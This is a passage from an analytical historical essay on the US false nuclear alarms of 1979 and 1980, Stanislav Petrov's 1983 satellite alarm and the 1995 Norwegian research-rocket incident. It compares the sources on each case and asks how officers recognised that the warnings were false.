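October is unlikely despite the hour, because Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described the conference to Brzezinski that same day as news, and told him that the White House switchboard could have connected him and Carter instantly. Odom had evidently listened to the call without waking Brzezinski. He may have done the same in June, since the Archive's 2020 headlines quote him on the call of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". He probably would not have put it that way if he had also telephoned Brzezinski three times about a possible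 nuclear war.

Brown's reports on the two incidents do not mention such a call. The fact sheet on the June alarm that Brzezinski (1980) circulated two days afterwards does not mention it either, although it compares that alarm with the one in November. Brzezinski probably combined the two alarms in memory, taking the hour and the larger number from June and the cause from November. The call may have happened in June in some less dramatic form, but a second-hand story told 16 years later is not enough to establish that.

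The date of the call to Brzezinski affects how one judges the 1979 case. Defense officials told reporters that the alarm had not been urgent enough to notify top officials, and the Archive considered this misleading on the grounds that Brzezinski had received the call. If the call came in June or never took place, the officials may have been telling the truth, and duty officers and generals settled the matter without needing a decision from the White House.

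### A separate test computer and better messages

NORAD had known before November 1979 that testing on its operational computers was risky. It had asked for a separate test computer, but the request was refused for "lack of funds", NORAD briefers told Hart. After the alarm, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months came through in less than two months. The new test facility, physically and electrically separate from the computers in Cheyenne Mountain, began operating in September 1980.

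GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by US congressional auditors, concluded that the facility should prevent another accident like the one in November. The auditors were less satisfied with the rest of the system. The Joint Chiefs had required NORAD to use standard military command computers that were inadequate for its work, and responsibility for the 427M project had been split among four Air Force contract offices.

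The June failures led to several changes. NORAD's routine test message no longer had the format of an attack report with zeros in it, so a stray digit could not turn it into one. An alarm sounded at NORAD whenever a real warning message went out, and a new display showed the staff what the other posts were receiving. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

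Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sending computer treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and transmits the remainder with the message. The receiving computer repeats the division. If it gets a different remainder, something has altered the message on the way.

Such a check can catch a zero that has become a two if the sender calculates the remainder before the faulty circuit changes the digit. NORAD therefore also installed programs that followed each message through its preparation and compared the result with the original data. Neither measure would have stopped the simulated attack of 1979, because its messages could have matched their original data perfectly even though the missiles did not exist. Preventing that kind of false alarm requires a check that the data came from a live sensor, or a separate test computer that keeps simulated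 data out of the warning system.

A later GAO report, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, found that NORAD had addressed the known faults but that "the false events have not stopped".

### Brown's "human safeguards" and Sagan's reply

The November alarm reassured Brown because people had found the errors in the system before anyone took a dangerous step. He credited the design, which allowed human judgement to override the computers. In June 1980 he went further and told Carter that the human safeguards would catch all false alerts, whatever their source, and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data.

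He sounded more anxious in his memorandum of 7 June, written the day after the chip's second alarm. He wrote that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. This weakens the case for human safeguards, because officers who correctly dismiss one false alarm may be slower to believe the next alarm.

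According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan objects that officials treated a good outcome as proof of a sound design. He regards the incidents as "normal accidents", failures to be expected in a system this complex, and thinks officials avoided the underlying problems by blaming a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. He also argues that the same errors could have been much more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

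A missile test during a false alarm is a realistic concern. On the evening of 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and the computed range of possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the president's airborne command post began to roll, and the threat assessment conference lasted five minutes, until it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. If NORAD's computers had displayed a simulated attack during those minutes, officers checking the sensors would have found real launches. They might still have noticed that the sensors showed two or four missiles, not 1,400, but they could not have dismissed the display as quickly as they did in November 1979.

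The radar report of 3 October 1979 supports Brown more than Sagan. NORAD repeatedly reported high confidence in the system, and the radar data indicated that a missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom thought that the Pentagon's duty officer should, technically, have called a conference with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. He was right, but he relied partly on waiting to see whether the missile landed. That risk is tolerable with one missile heading for the sea, but not with hundreds heading for cities and bomber bases.

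Brown's argument also covers only the US chain of command. He could show that sending crews to their bombers was far from ordering an attack, but Soviet officers might have read such preparations differently. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet alert, and then a further American response. A US defense official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

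## Why did Stanislav Petrov judge the 1983 satellite warning false?

The best-known Soviet false alarm began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the command centre of the Oko satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Within minutes it reported four more and raised its warning to "missile attack". The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told the command post of the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

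Petrov probably knew the warning software better than most duty officers. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a 44-year-old software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and worked regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with the system. Chatham House reports that he was standing in for a sick colleague that night and had been debugging the main computer for several weeks.

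Most of the evidence about the next few minutes comes from Petrov himself, chiefly through David Hoffman, who interviewed him for the Washington Post and again in January 2006, and told the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Podvig's 2025 paper draws on Hoffman for the sequence of events. The alarm went automatically to the army's command post and apparently on to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The operators' visual check did not confirm a launch, and Petrov then reported his assessment.

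Forden instead writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. Podvig's version is more likely, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information, so it must already have had the alarm. Petrov could add his opinion to the warning, but he could not have kept it from Moscow by saying nothing.

### Why the satellites looked at the edge of the earth

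Oko satellites followed elongated orbits of just under 12 hours, ranging from about 600 kilometres above the southern hemisphere to about 39,700 kilometres above the northern one. A satellite moves slowly at the far end of its orbit, and each one could watch the US missile fields for about six hours a day. Continuous coverage therefore needed at least four satellites. The design provided for nine, but Podvig counts seven working in September 1983.

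From Montana, a satellite in its working position would have been low above the northern horizon. Podvig's 2002 history of the system gives its maximum elevation as about 12 degrees, seen from the point where a missile's engine burns out. At that point, 140 kilometres up, the earth's horizon is about 12 degrees below the horizontal, so the line of sight from a satellite 12 degrees above the horizontal just clears the earth, and the hot exhaust appears against black space. The lower the satellite is in the sky, the sooner the missile stands out. Forden puts the missile's height when it becomes visible at five to ten miles.

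Western writers usually attribute this choice to the poor quality of Soviet infrared sensors, which could not pick out a missile against the bright ground. Podvig thinks other considerations mattered as much. A satellite fixed above the United States would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory. Placing it in such a high orbit would also have been expensive, since the early satellites lasted only about two years on average. The planners wanted warning of a large attack from US soil, and they deliberately left out submarine launches and did not require the system to detect isolated missiles.

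The grazing view also protected against reflected sunlight, which had to cross a longer stretch of absorbing air to reach the sensor.

### How sunlight could have looked like five missiles

*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) offers an explanation of how this protection failed. The three were outside analysts who worked from the satellites' orbits and the sun's position, and they called their explanation a guess.

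Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But when the sun, a cloud and the satellite line up, the cloud can reflect like a mirror and send many times more light in one direction. Forden and colleagues calculated that this happened near the autumn equinox with Cosmos 1382, which was watching Malmstrom from above northern Europe. High clouds would also have been above most of the air that absorbs the light. Different clouds then reached the right position one after another, and the computer reported one launch, then two, and eventually five.

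Forden later found a similar effect in a US satellite picture. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), he describes an infrared image of a rocket launch in California in November 2006. Clouds near the edge of the earth are unusually bright in the image because the sun, earth and satellite had almost lined up. He acknowledges that combining several minutes of images exaggerated the brightness. The picture shows that the effect occurs, but not that it occurred over Montana in 1983.

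The alignment in 1983 was probably looser than Forden and colleagues suggest. They write that a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom would have continued to the sun. But midnight in Moscow is two in the afternoon in Montana, when the late-September sun is about 40 degrees above the horizon, roughly to the south. A line from a satellite low in the north would have run into the ground. A level mirror would have reflected the sun towards the satellite only if both were equally high in the sky. With the sun at 40 degrees and the satellite at 12, the reflecting surface had to tilt by about 14 degrees. Cloud tops are uneven, and the sun and a satellite over northern Europe were on nearly opposite sides of the sky, so a strong reflection was still possible without a perfect line.

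The reconstruction also does not explain why the software classified the reflections as missiles. Forden and colleagues' article on the two countries' satellites explained that the US system compared each patch of the image with the same patch ten seconds earlier, because a missile climbs while a cloud hardly moves. They did not know how the Soviet program worked. It may have had no such test, or a series of clouds lighting up in turn may have looked enough like movement to pass one.

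Soviet sources confirm only part of this. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, revealed the incident in his memoirs in the early 1990s. A high-level commission had sent its findings to the minister of defence. According to Podvig, it reportedly found that the software processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. This supports sunlight as the cause, but does not mention clouds, Malmstrom or the equinox. Podvig's 2002 history attributes the alarm to sun reflections, but it is not independent support for the reconstruction, which he had helped to write.

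Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first. A mirror reflection travels in one direction, so satellites elsewhere should not have detected it. The other accounts mention only one satellite, and Chatham House may have misunderstood its source. If its account is right, the mirror explanation is incomplete.

The date matters too, because the explanation depends on the equinox. A semi-official Russian history of the country's missile and space defences dates the episode to July 1983. At that hour in July, the sun over Montana is about 60 degrees high, and clouds would have to tilt even more to reflect it towards a satellite near the horizon. Podvig wrote on his Russian Nuclear Forces Project website in 2022 that the July date may be an error. It may also refer to another false alarm, since the same book describes alarms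 reaching the General Staff fairly regularly. September is the better-supported date, but the published accounts that use it rely heavily on Petrov.

Whether sunlight counts as an unfamiliar condition depends on how narrowly one defines the condition. Podvig writes that Oko's designers had several satellites watch the same area partly so that direct sunlight or cloud reflections would not blind all of them at once. They had therefore planned for sunlight that could make a satellite miss a launch, but evidently not for reflections that the software would report as launches. Oko had entered service in December 1982, so this was its first autumn on duty.

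### Petrov's reasons and when he had them

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. He had too little time to have weighed them all at once, although writers often list them together as if he had. He decided less than five minutes after the alarm began, according to the editors of Peace Magazine, who reprinted the Forden article in 2001 with extracts from Hoffman's interview. Russia Matters gives the time as ten minutes.

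| Reason | Source | When it became available |
|---|---|---|
| A surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year | Hoffman's book (2009), cited by Podvig | Before the alarm |
| The system was new and had known flaws | Hoffman's Post interview (by 2001) and book | Before the alarm |
| The computer's reliability reading was too high | Chatham House, which names no interview | During the first reports |
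| The visual check showed no missile | Podvig; Chatham House differs | Within minutes |
| Five missiles were too few for a first strike | Hoffman's Post interview (by 2001) | After the fifth report |
| Radar showed no missiles | Hoffman's Post interview (by 2001) | About 15 minutes after a launch |

The lack of radar confirmation could not have been evidence of a false alarm when Petrov made his report. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars could detect a missile from Montana only in about the last 15 minutes of its half-hour flight. Five or even ten minutes after launch, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. The empty radar screens confirmed that Petrov was right only after he had reported. He may have later remembered this confirmation as one of his original reasons, or, under stress, he may have mistaken the empty screens for evidence at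 the time.

Petrov's best-known reason was the number of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told Hoffman. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and the planners had designed Oko on the same assumption. According to Chatham House, he also did not expect an attack from only one base. His argument about numbers was good, but it depended on the count staying low. The count rose from one to five while he was deciding, and he could not know that it would stop. If sunlight had produced hundreds of reported launches, Petrov would have lost his main reason for doubt, and Forden points out that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake.

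Accounts differ on the visual check. Podvig writes that it did not confirm the launches, while Chatham House says that poor weather made it impossible. The absence of a visible exhaust plume was evidence against a launch only if the operators had a clear view of the area. Even a clear view may not have settled the question, because the visual channel was only auxiliary and its small telescopes most likely gave a wide-angle view.

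Of Petrov's reasons, the reliability reading is the one most closely tied to his expertise. Chatham House reports that the console displayed a "3", the highest level, and that Petrov began to suspect a fault because the system could not technically reach that level in those conditions. An officer without his background would probably have taken the figure as a reason to trust the warning. If the account is accurate, Petrov noticed that the software was behaving abnormally, which is close to recognising an unfamiliar condition. But Podvig's summary of Petrov's reasons does not mention the reading.

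Distrust of the system was reasonable. Of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. In the summer before the alarm, one new satellite failed to reach its working orbit and another destroyed itself. Petrov's descriptions of the system varied, however. He told Time in 2015 that its builders had meant to rule out false alarms. His descriptions are compatible, since an engineer can know that a system falls short of its purpose, but they give different impressions of how surprised he was.

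Petrov also admitted that he was guessing. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) quotes him recalling 15 seconds of shock, then minutes with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50.

If Petrov really thought a real attack was as likely as a false alarm, his report was more definite than his belief, but it could still have been the right report. If he wrongly called a real attack false, the radars would have detected it some ten minutes later, whereas wrongly confirming a false alarm would have pushed nervous leaders towards preparing a launch. With even odds, it makes sense to risk the mistake that others can still correct. None of the interviews shows Petrov reasoning this way, but it would explain why he reported so firmly when he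 was so unsure of the facts.

### Did he prevent a war?

Russia Matters gives the standard account, that Petrov's decision prevented a nuclear war, and Chatham House argues that the alarm could very easily have led to retaliation. US-Soviet relations were bad. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Leaders who expect an attack are more likely to believe a warning of one, and since 1981 Soviet intelligence had been collecting signs of a possible US first strike. Yuri Andropov, who had initiated that effort, now led the country.

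Podvig agrees that Petrov acted well but disputes that he saved the world. At least three higher command centres still had to assess the alarm. Even if all of them had accepted it, the leadership would at most have issued the preliminary command and waited for nuclear explosions, which would not have occurred.

The officers above Petrov had also experienced false alarms. Besides the training-data alarm of January 1978, Podvig records one in March 1979, when a computer processed the path of a US missile used for calibration as if it were real. Neither event started the procedure for retaliation. Podvig finds no evidence that anyone at the higher command centres was ready to accept the 1983 alarm as a real attack, or that the General Staff considered acting on it.

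This argument is more convincing about Soviet launch procedure than about what people in Moscow thought that night. Even Chatham House accepts that the Soviet Union probably planned to launch under attack rather than on warning. If it planned to wait for explosions, it is hard to see how a false report of five missiles could have started a war. But the lack of evidence that the General Staff took the alarm seriously proves little, because so few Soviet documents are available. Podvig has also become more cautious. In 2022 he called it certain that someone would have recognised the alarm as false at some stage, and by 2025 he called it likely.

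If Petrov had wrongly confirmed the attack, the senior command posts would have had the computer's alarm and the word of the officer whose crew could see the satellite pictures, with no radar data for another ten minutes. They could still have rejected the warning because it showed only five missiles or because the system was new. But the preliminary command would have become more likely, in a month when neither side trusted the other. Petrov probably reduced a small risk of a dangerous alert. Crediting him with preventing a war means assuming that Soviet leaders would have abandoned their own plan.

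Petrov's decision was still brave, despite Podvig's objection. Podvig wrote in 2022 for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project that the satellites' designers were proud that computers made the assessment instead of people, so it took courage to call the next command post and insist that the computer was wrong. Petrov did not know what would follow if he confirmed the alarm or kept silent.

Petrov's superiors did not reward him. Votintsev praised him at first, but investigators then pressed him about not writing down events as they happened. Petrov believed that they wanted a scapegoat. Forden's 2008 article says that he was court-martialled, but the other accounts mention only an investigation. Petrov was not the only person blamed, since the semi-official history records a "stern conversation" between the minister of defence and the system's chief designer. In 2004 Petrov told the Moscow News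 that if he had been decorated, someone would have had to take the blame for the system. He added that foreigners exaggerated his heroism.

### The new software and the second viewing angle

After the alarm, programmers rewrote the software to better filter out such reflections, according to Russia Matters. Oko's satellites sent their data to the ground for processing, so engineers could build up a detailed record of how the earth looked in different seasons and weather. Forden and colleagues thought such records could lead to satellites with fewer false alarms.

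The Soviet Union also added a satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above the same point on the equator. Cosmos 1546, launched in March 1984, reached its position over the Atlantic in May. It had a view of the missile fields from a different direction than the satellites over northern Europe. A missile's exhaust gives off heat in all directions, so it should be detectable from both positions. A mirror reflection is unlikely to reach both at the same time, so a launch detected from only one is suspect.

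Podvig notes that the new satellite was the same type as the others, viewed the missile fields at the same grazing angle, and was also vulnerable to sunlight and cloud reflections. Comparing two views protected against false alarms because the two were unlikely to be wrong at the same time.

Forden and colleagues treat this launch as a sign that sunlight caused the alarm. The launch is weak evidence for that, because the Soviet Union had registered the orbital position in 1981 and had originally planned to start using it in 1982, before the alarm. The alarm may still have hastened the launch. The second view was also unavailable from December 1986 to December 1987, when no working satellite occupied that position.

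## How did Russian officers decide that the 1995 Norwegian rocket was not an attack?

At 06:24 GMT (9:24 a.m. in Moscow) on 25 January 1995, a Norwegian and American team launched a rocket from the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the Northern Lights. Russian radars detected it. The radars were working properly and the rocket was real, so a second viewing angle would not have helped. The officers on duty did not know what the rocket was for, although Norway had told Moscow a month earlier.

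### A research rocket that resembled a Trident

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII. *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, Higgins's article in the Independent the following week, gives its length as 21 metres, its weight as about six tons and its flight time as 23 minutes. The last engine burned out 93 seconds after launch. The rocket then coasted north on a very steep path, climbed to about 1,500 kilometres and came down in the sea off Spitsbergen. Andøya had launched more than 600 research rockets since 1962, but Podvig notes that this one was significantly larger than any before it.

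Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of the Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The radar that detected the rocket was about 700 kilometres from Andøya, and at that distance the earth's curvature hid anything below about 40 kilometres. The first two stages fell away below that height. The third also burned out below it, but momentum carried it up into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage. The fourth stage then climbed like a Trident powered by its second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this combination. They inferred this from the physics, not from Russian documents.

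The Black Brant research rocket should not have resembled a Trident for long. A Trident has a third stage, which would have fired soon after the Black Brant's last engine stopped. Once that engine stopped, the Black Brant was only coasting, and a computer can predict where a coasting object will land.

The rocket was also heading away from Russia. Forden and colleagues attribute the alarm to the fear that a single missile could begin a war by blinding Russian radars just before the main attack. The rocket was flying north over the Arctic, and its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high on that route could have blinded the radars.

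Anatoly Sokolov, who commanded the Russian radar forces, gave a simpler reason soon after the event. He said that the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres on a flatter path, and that this was the distance to Moscow. His figure for the range is plausible, since a rocket that climbs to 1,500 kilometres could cover roughly 3,000 if aimed for distance. But Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, so the rocket had more than enough power to reach the city, and only its direction showed that it would not.

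### The lost notice

On 21 December 1994 the Norwegian Foreign Ministry sent the embassies in Oslo a note announcing three launches between 15 January and 10 February, one of them a Black Brant XII. The note gave a seven-hour window each day, because the exact time depended on conditions, and listed the areas of sea where the stages would fall. The centre of the last area was about 1,800 kilometres north of the range, so a careful reader could have worked out that this was a powerful rocket. The ministry did not mention in the note that the rocket was larger than its predecessors or might look like a missile.

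According to Higgins, Norway also sent a notice over the international air traffic control network and, on the day of the launch, announced the time and place to ships by radio. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that morning.

The Russian Foreign Ministry blamed the military. In The Moscow Times' *Ministry Warned, Twice*, the ministry official Yury Fokin insisted that his colleagues had relayed the announcement to the Defence Ministry on 28 December and again on 30 December. The Defence Ministry would not comment. Fokin was defending his own department, but he gave dates that the Defence Ministry could have disputed. Sokolov said that nobody had informed the radar forces. If both men were right, the notice reached the Defence Ministry but not the radar crews.

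Podvig also thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the notice. But someone may have passed it on without anyone noticing the type of rocket. After 600 harmless launches, a crew expecting another small rocket could still have been alarmed by what appeared on the screen.

### What the officers passed up the chain

The most detailed account of the next few minutes is a Washington Post article by David Hoffman, which Roberts (1998) reprinted in *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate. Hoffman relied largely on Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Cheget, the briefcase terminal that connects the Russian president to the nuclear command system.

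According to Devyanin, the radar operators could be reprimanded for panicking and raising a false alarm, but they also feared missing a real threat. Everyone remembered 1987, when a young German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. The rocket could also have hit the submarine bases on the Kola peninsula within five or six minutes. So the operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty reasoned the same way and passed on the alert, which entered the leadership's communication network and activated the three Chegets belonging to President Boris Yeltsin, Defence Minister Pavel Grachev and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov.

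Devyanin knew the equipment as well as anyone, but Hoffman does not say he was at a command post that morning, so some of his account may describe what the system was built to do rather than what happened. The first step is better supported, because Sokolov independently described a duty officer reporting a ballistic missile from Norwegian territory.

Podvig says the radar was the one near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. A 2014 article in the Russian army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda instead tells the story as part of the history of the Pechora radar, further east. Both stations may have tracked the rocket, since Kolesnikov boasted at the time that three stations had tracked it.

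That afternoon the news agency Interfax, citing a military source, wrongly reported that Russian defences had shot down a rocket from northern Europe. The dollar rose, and a Norwegian bank telephoned the Andøya range to ask whether the range was responsible. Interfax withdrew the story after about an hour. Podvig points out that Russia had no missile defences in the region, so the report should have raised doubts immediately.

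### Was Yeltsin's terminal activated?

The claim that Yeltsin used his terminal comes first from Yeltsin himself. In The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*, he says he used his "black" suitcase for the first time on the day of the launch, spoke to the defence minister and the generals, and followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He was talking to a senior journalist from Interfax, which had just had to withdraw its story.

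Yeltsin had good reasons to make the most of the event. The army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he used the interview to praise its efficiency. He suggested that somebody had fired the rocket to test Russia and had not expected the radars to detect something so small. But the rocket was one of the largest ever launched from Andøya and carried many radio transmitters. Diplomats in Moscow suspected that he was exaggerating the incident for domestic purposes.

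Podvig goes further in his 2025 paper, writing that no disinterested person with knowledge of the system has confirmed that the terminals came on that day, and that there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin the day after. His source for the demonstration is a 2014 message from Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command. Blair's account is interesting because he had not played the incident down, and had told Hoffman in 1998 that a signal had gone out to the Russian strategic forces to raise their readiness.

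Podvig came to this view after 2005. The 2000 article he co-wrote with Forden and others says that Yeltsin took a direct part in assessing the alarm. His 2005 memo for PONARS Eurasia, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, says that the alarm apparently went all the way up the chain. By 2020 he thought that it was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin and had probably stopped at about the level of the early-warning army. He based this on how the system works and on conversations with people who knew it.

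Other Russians accepted Yeltsin's version. In the PBS Frontline interview *alexander pikayev*, Pikayev, who had surveyed the early-warning system in 1997, says that the information reached the national command and that Yeltsin was able to use his nuclear briefcase. Neither he nor Devyanin is known to have been with Yeltsin that day. The evidence seems to slightly favour Podvig's later view. An alarm almost certainly reached a command centre in Moscow, but the evidence that it reached Yeltsin comes mainly from Yeltsin himself, who benefited from saying so.

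### How the track settled the question

Accounts of how long the officers took to decide range from one minute to half an hour. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects many of these accounts.

| Source | Date | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Yeltsin | January 1995 | "In a minute" |
| Officers at a warning station, quoted in the newspaper Izvestia | August 1997 | "Quick to sort it out" |
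| Nikolai Sokov, a former diplomat | October 1997 | "A matter of minutes" |
| Forden and colleagues, citing later reports | 2000 | About 10 minutes |
| The newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, citing people who were present | January 2020 | About half an hour |

These figures may describe different things. The rocket stopped accelerating after a minute and a half, so a good radar could have produced a first estimate of its landing point soon afterwards. Yeltsin's figure of one minute is optimistic, but it could be the time from detection to that first estimate. Ten minutes after launch, the rocket was near its highest point and almost halfway through its flight. The half-hour figure is longer than the whole flight and presumably includes the time the command posts took to stand down.

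The clearest explanation of the decision is in the Izvestia interview, where an officer said that the trajectory led towards Spitsbergen and "required no extraordinary actions on our part". If he was right, the crew relied on an impact prediction, which was missing in 1960. The predicted impact was in the Arctic Ocean, and each further minute of tracking would have narrowed the predicted area.

An impact point in the ocean rules out an attack on Moscow or the submarine bases, but not a blinding explosion, because a warhead meant for that purpose would go off in space and never land. To dismiss that possibility, officers needed either to watch the rocket pass the dangerous part of its route or to know that no main attack was following. Forden and colleagues argue that the officers knew no main attack was following. The Oko satellites were working well in 1995, had the American missile fields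 in view, and would have detected a mass launch within minutes. This is a Western inference, though a strong one. The satellites could not watch the oceans, and Forden and colleagues suggest that the alert lasted as long as ten minutes because officers were uncertain about other Tridents.

Waiting was therefore the right method, but a real attack would have left little time for it. The same authors estimate that a Trident fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected it. If Russian commanders really did watch the rocket for ten minutes, they used roughly all the warning they would have had in an attack. Waiting that long makes sense only for a country that does not plan to launch before the first explosions, or for officers who already doubt that they are under attack.

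Unlike in 1979, checking other sensors would only have confirmed the report. Without the launch notice, the crews had to wait until the track showed where the rocket was going. It is unclear whether a program would have flagged such a track as unusual, since it looked so much like a missile's.

### How dangerous was it?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". He meant that, for the first time, the leader of a nuclear power had opened his nuclear briefcase in earnest and could order an immediate launch. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control writer, claimed in 2013 that a global nuclear war had almost begun by mistake. He believed that senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch.

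Podvig rated the incident's danger three out of ten in an interview with Russia Matters. His main argument is that the Russian system is not designed to fire anything in response to one missile, and this does not depend on whether the briefcase was open. As in 1983, the most the leaders could have done was issue the preliminary command, and nobody claims that they did.

This is a good answer to Pry, whose case depends on the open briefcase, and a better one to Cirincione, who says what he believes the generals advised but cites no witness. But it is a little too simple as an answer to the theory of a blinding attack. Planners who feared such an attack had to take a single missile seriously, because the radars might no longer be working by the time a second appeared. The preliminary command would then have been a natural precaution.

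The evidence on the nuclear forces is mixed. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, well short of a full one. Blair's account of a signal to the strategic forces would fit that. Sokov, however, reported that the alert never reached the launch crews at the missile bases. These accounts are all compatible with a short rise in readiness at headquarters that ended before it reached those crews.

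The Russian military establishment had an interest in making the alarm look important while playing down the risk. Vladimir Dvorkin, who headed a military research institute, told Hoffman that there had been no danger at all and that no leader would launch over one missile. The military also maintained that the system had worked exactly as intended. According to Izvestia's sources, the Strategic Missile Forces were trying to take over the warning system, and publicizing the incident helped those who ran the system show Yeltsin how useful they were.

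"Routine" is probably too mild a word, since Sokolov admitted that his officers were under stress. Theodore Postol, who co-wrote the Trident comparison, noted that the alert happened when there was no crisis, and that people watching the same track during a confrontation would have been much less relaxed. His point holds even if Podvig is right about the procedure. Podvig's reassurance is also about Russia as it was in 1995. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against the country as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig suspects that the procedure has changed little, but accepts that a real move to launch on warning would make such alarms more dangerous.

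Retellings have departed from the evidence. For example, NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil* wrongly dates the launch to June and says Yeltsin defied protocol, though no first-hand account says he did.

The 1995 event may not have been a false alarm. Devyanin says the operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, which was true. If the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile, as Sokov says, the software did raise a false alarm, but the officers passed on a more cautious report. Podvig's paper uses the headings "September 1983 false alarm" and "January 1995 event", though he thinks the system did generate an alarm in 1995. The term "false alarm" fits the computers' classification better than the conduct of the officers, who reported a real launch without saying what the missile was.

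### Launch notification since 1995

Norway updated its notification procedures after the incident, according to Podvig. A 1988 agreement already required the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, but it did not cover a research rocket launched from a third country.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would exchange warning data, but it never opened. States that participate in the Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, including Norway and Russia, commit to announcing launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance. The code is not legally binding and does not mention research rockets by name.

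New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also required launch notices, but it expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement is separate and did not expire with it. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice under the 1988 agreement. All these arrangements cover notice from one government to another, but in 1995 Norway had notified the Russian government in good time, and the notice was lost within that government.

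## Do four correct judgements show that people are good at recognising unfamiliar conditions?

In all four cases, people correctly rejected the report of an attack. The evidence they had and how soon they had it differed from case to case.

| Year | Sign that counted most | When it was available | Did anyone identify the cause during the alarm? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | No impact predictions followed the radar echoes | Within a minute or two | No, a later investigation did | Two official histories that agree but say little about the people |
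| 1979 | Satellites and radars detected no launches | After about one minute | Not on record, and engineers never reproduced the failure | A report to the president within two weeks, written partly to reassure him |
| 1983 | Five missiles were too few, and the satellite system was new and faulty | The faults before the alarm, the count within minutes | No | Mainly Petrov's own interviews, given years later |
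| 1995 | The track led to the sea near Spitsbergen | From about 90 seconds after launch, with growing certainty | Apparently not | Newspaper interviews, and no published records from the command posts |

### What gave the false reports away

In 1960 and 1995, officers relied on the predicted impact point that a missile track should produce. In 1960 there was no prediction, and in 1995 the predicted point was in the Arctic Ocean. An attack on cities or bases would have been very unlikely to produce either result, so both were strong evidence against an attack, provided the computer that made the predictions was working. In 1960, during the Thule radar's first week on duty, a fault in that computer would have looked just like a harmless object.

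In 1979 the display and the sensors disagreed. Forden, who studied the incidents of 1979, June 1980, 1983 and 1995, gives most of the credit to satellites. He writes that in every case except 1983, the decision not to respond came when the satellites showed no sign of a massive attack. On that reading, the officers did little more than check a working instrument. They deserve slightly more credit than that, because somebody had to think of checking the raw data behind the finished display and trust it more than the display. But this is a modest skill, and officers had learned it as a procedure.

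Petrov's argument about numbers required more thought, but it is also more fragile because it depends on the enemy attacking in the way the defender expects. Five missiles counted against an attack in 1983 because Soviet officers had learned that a first strike would be massive. In 1995 a single missile worried Russian officers because it might have been launched to blind their radars at the start of an attack. Officers therefore interpreted a very small number of missiles in opposite ways, depending on the kind of war they had in mind.

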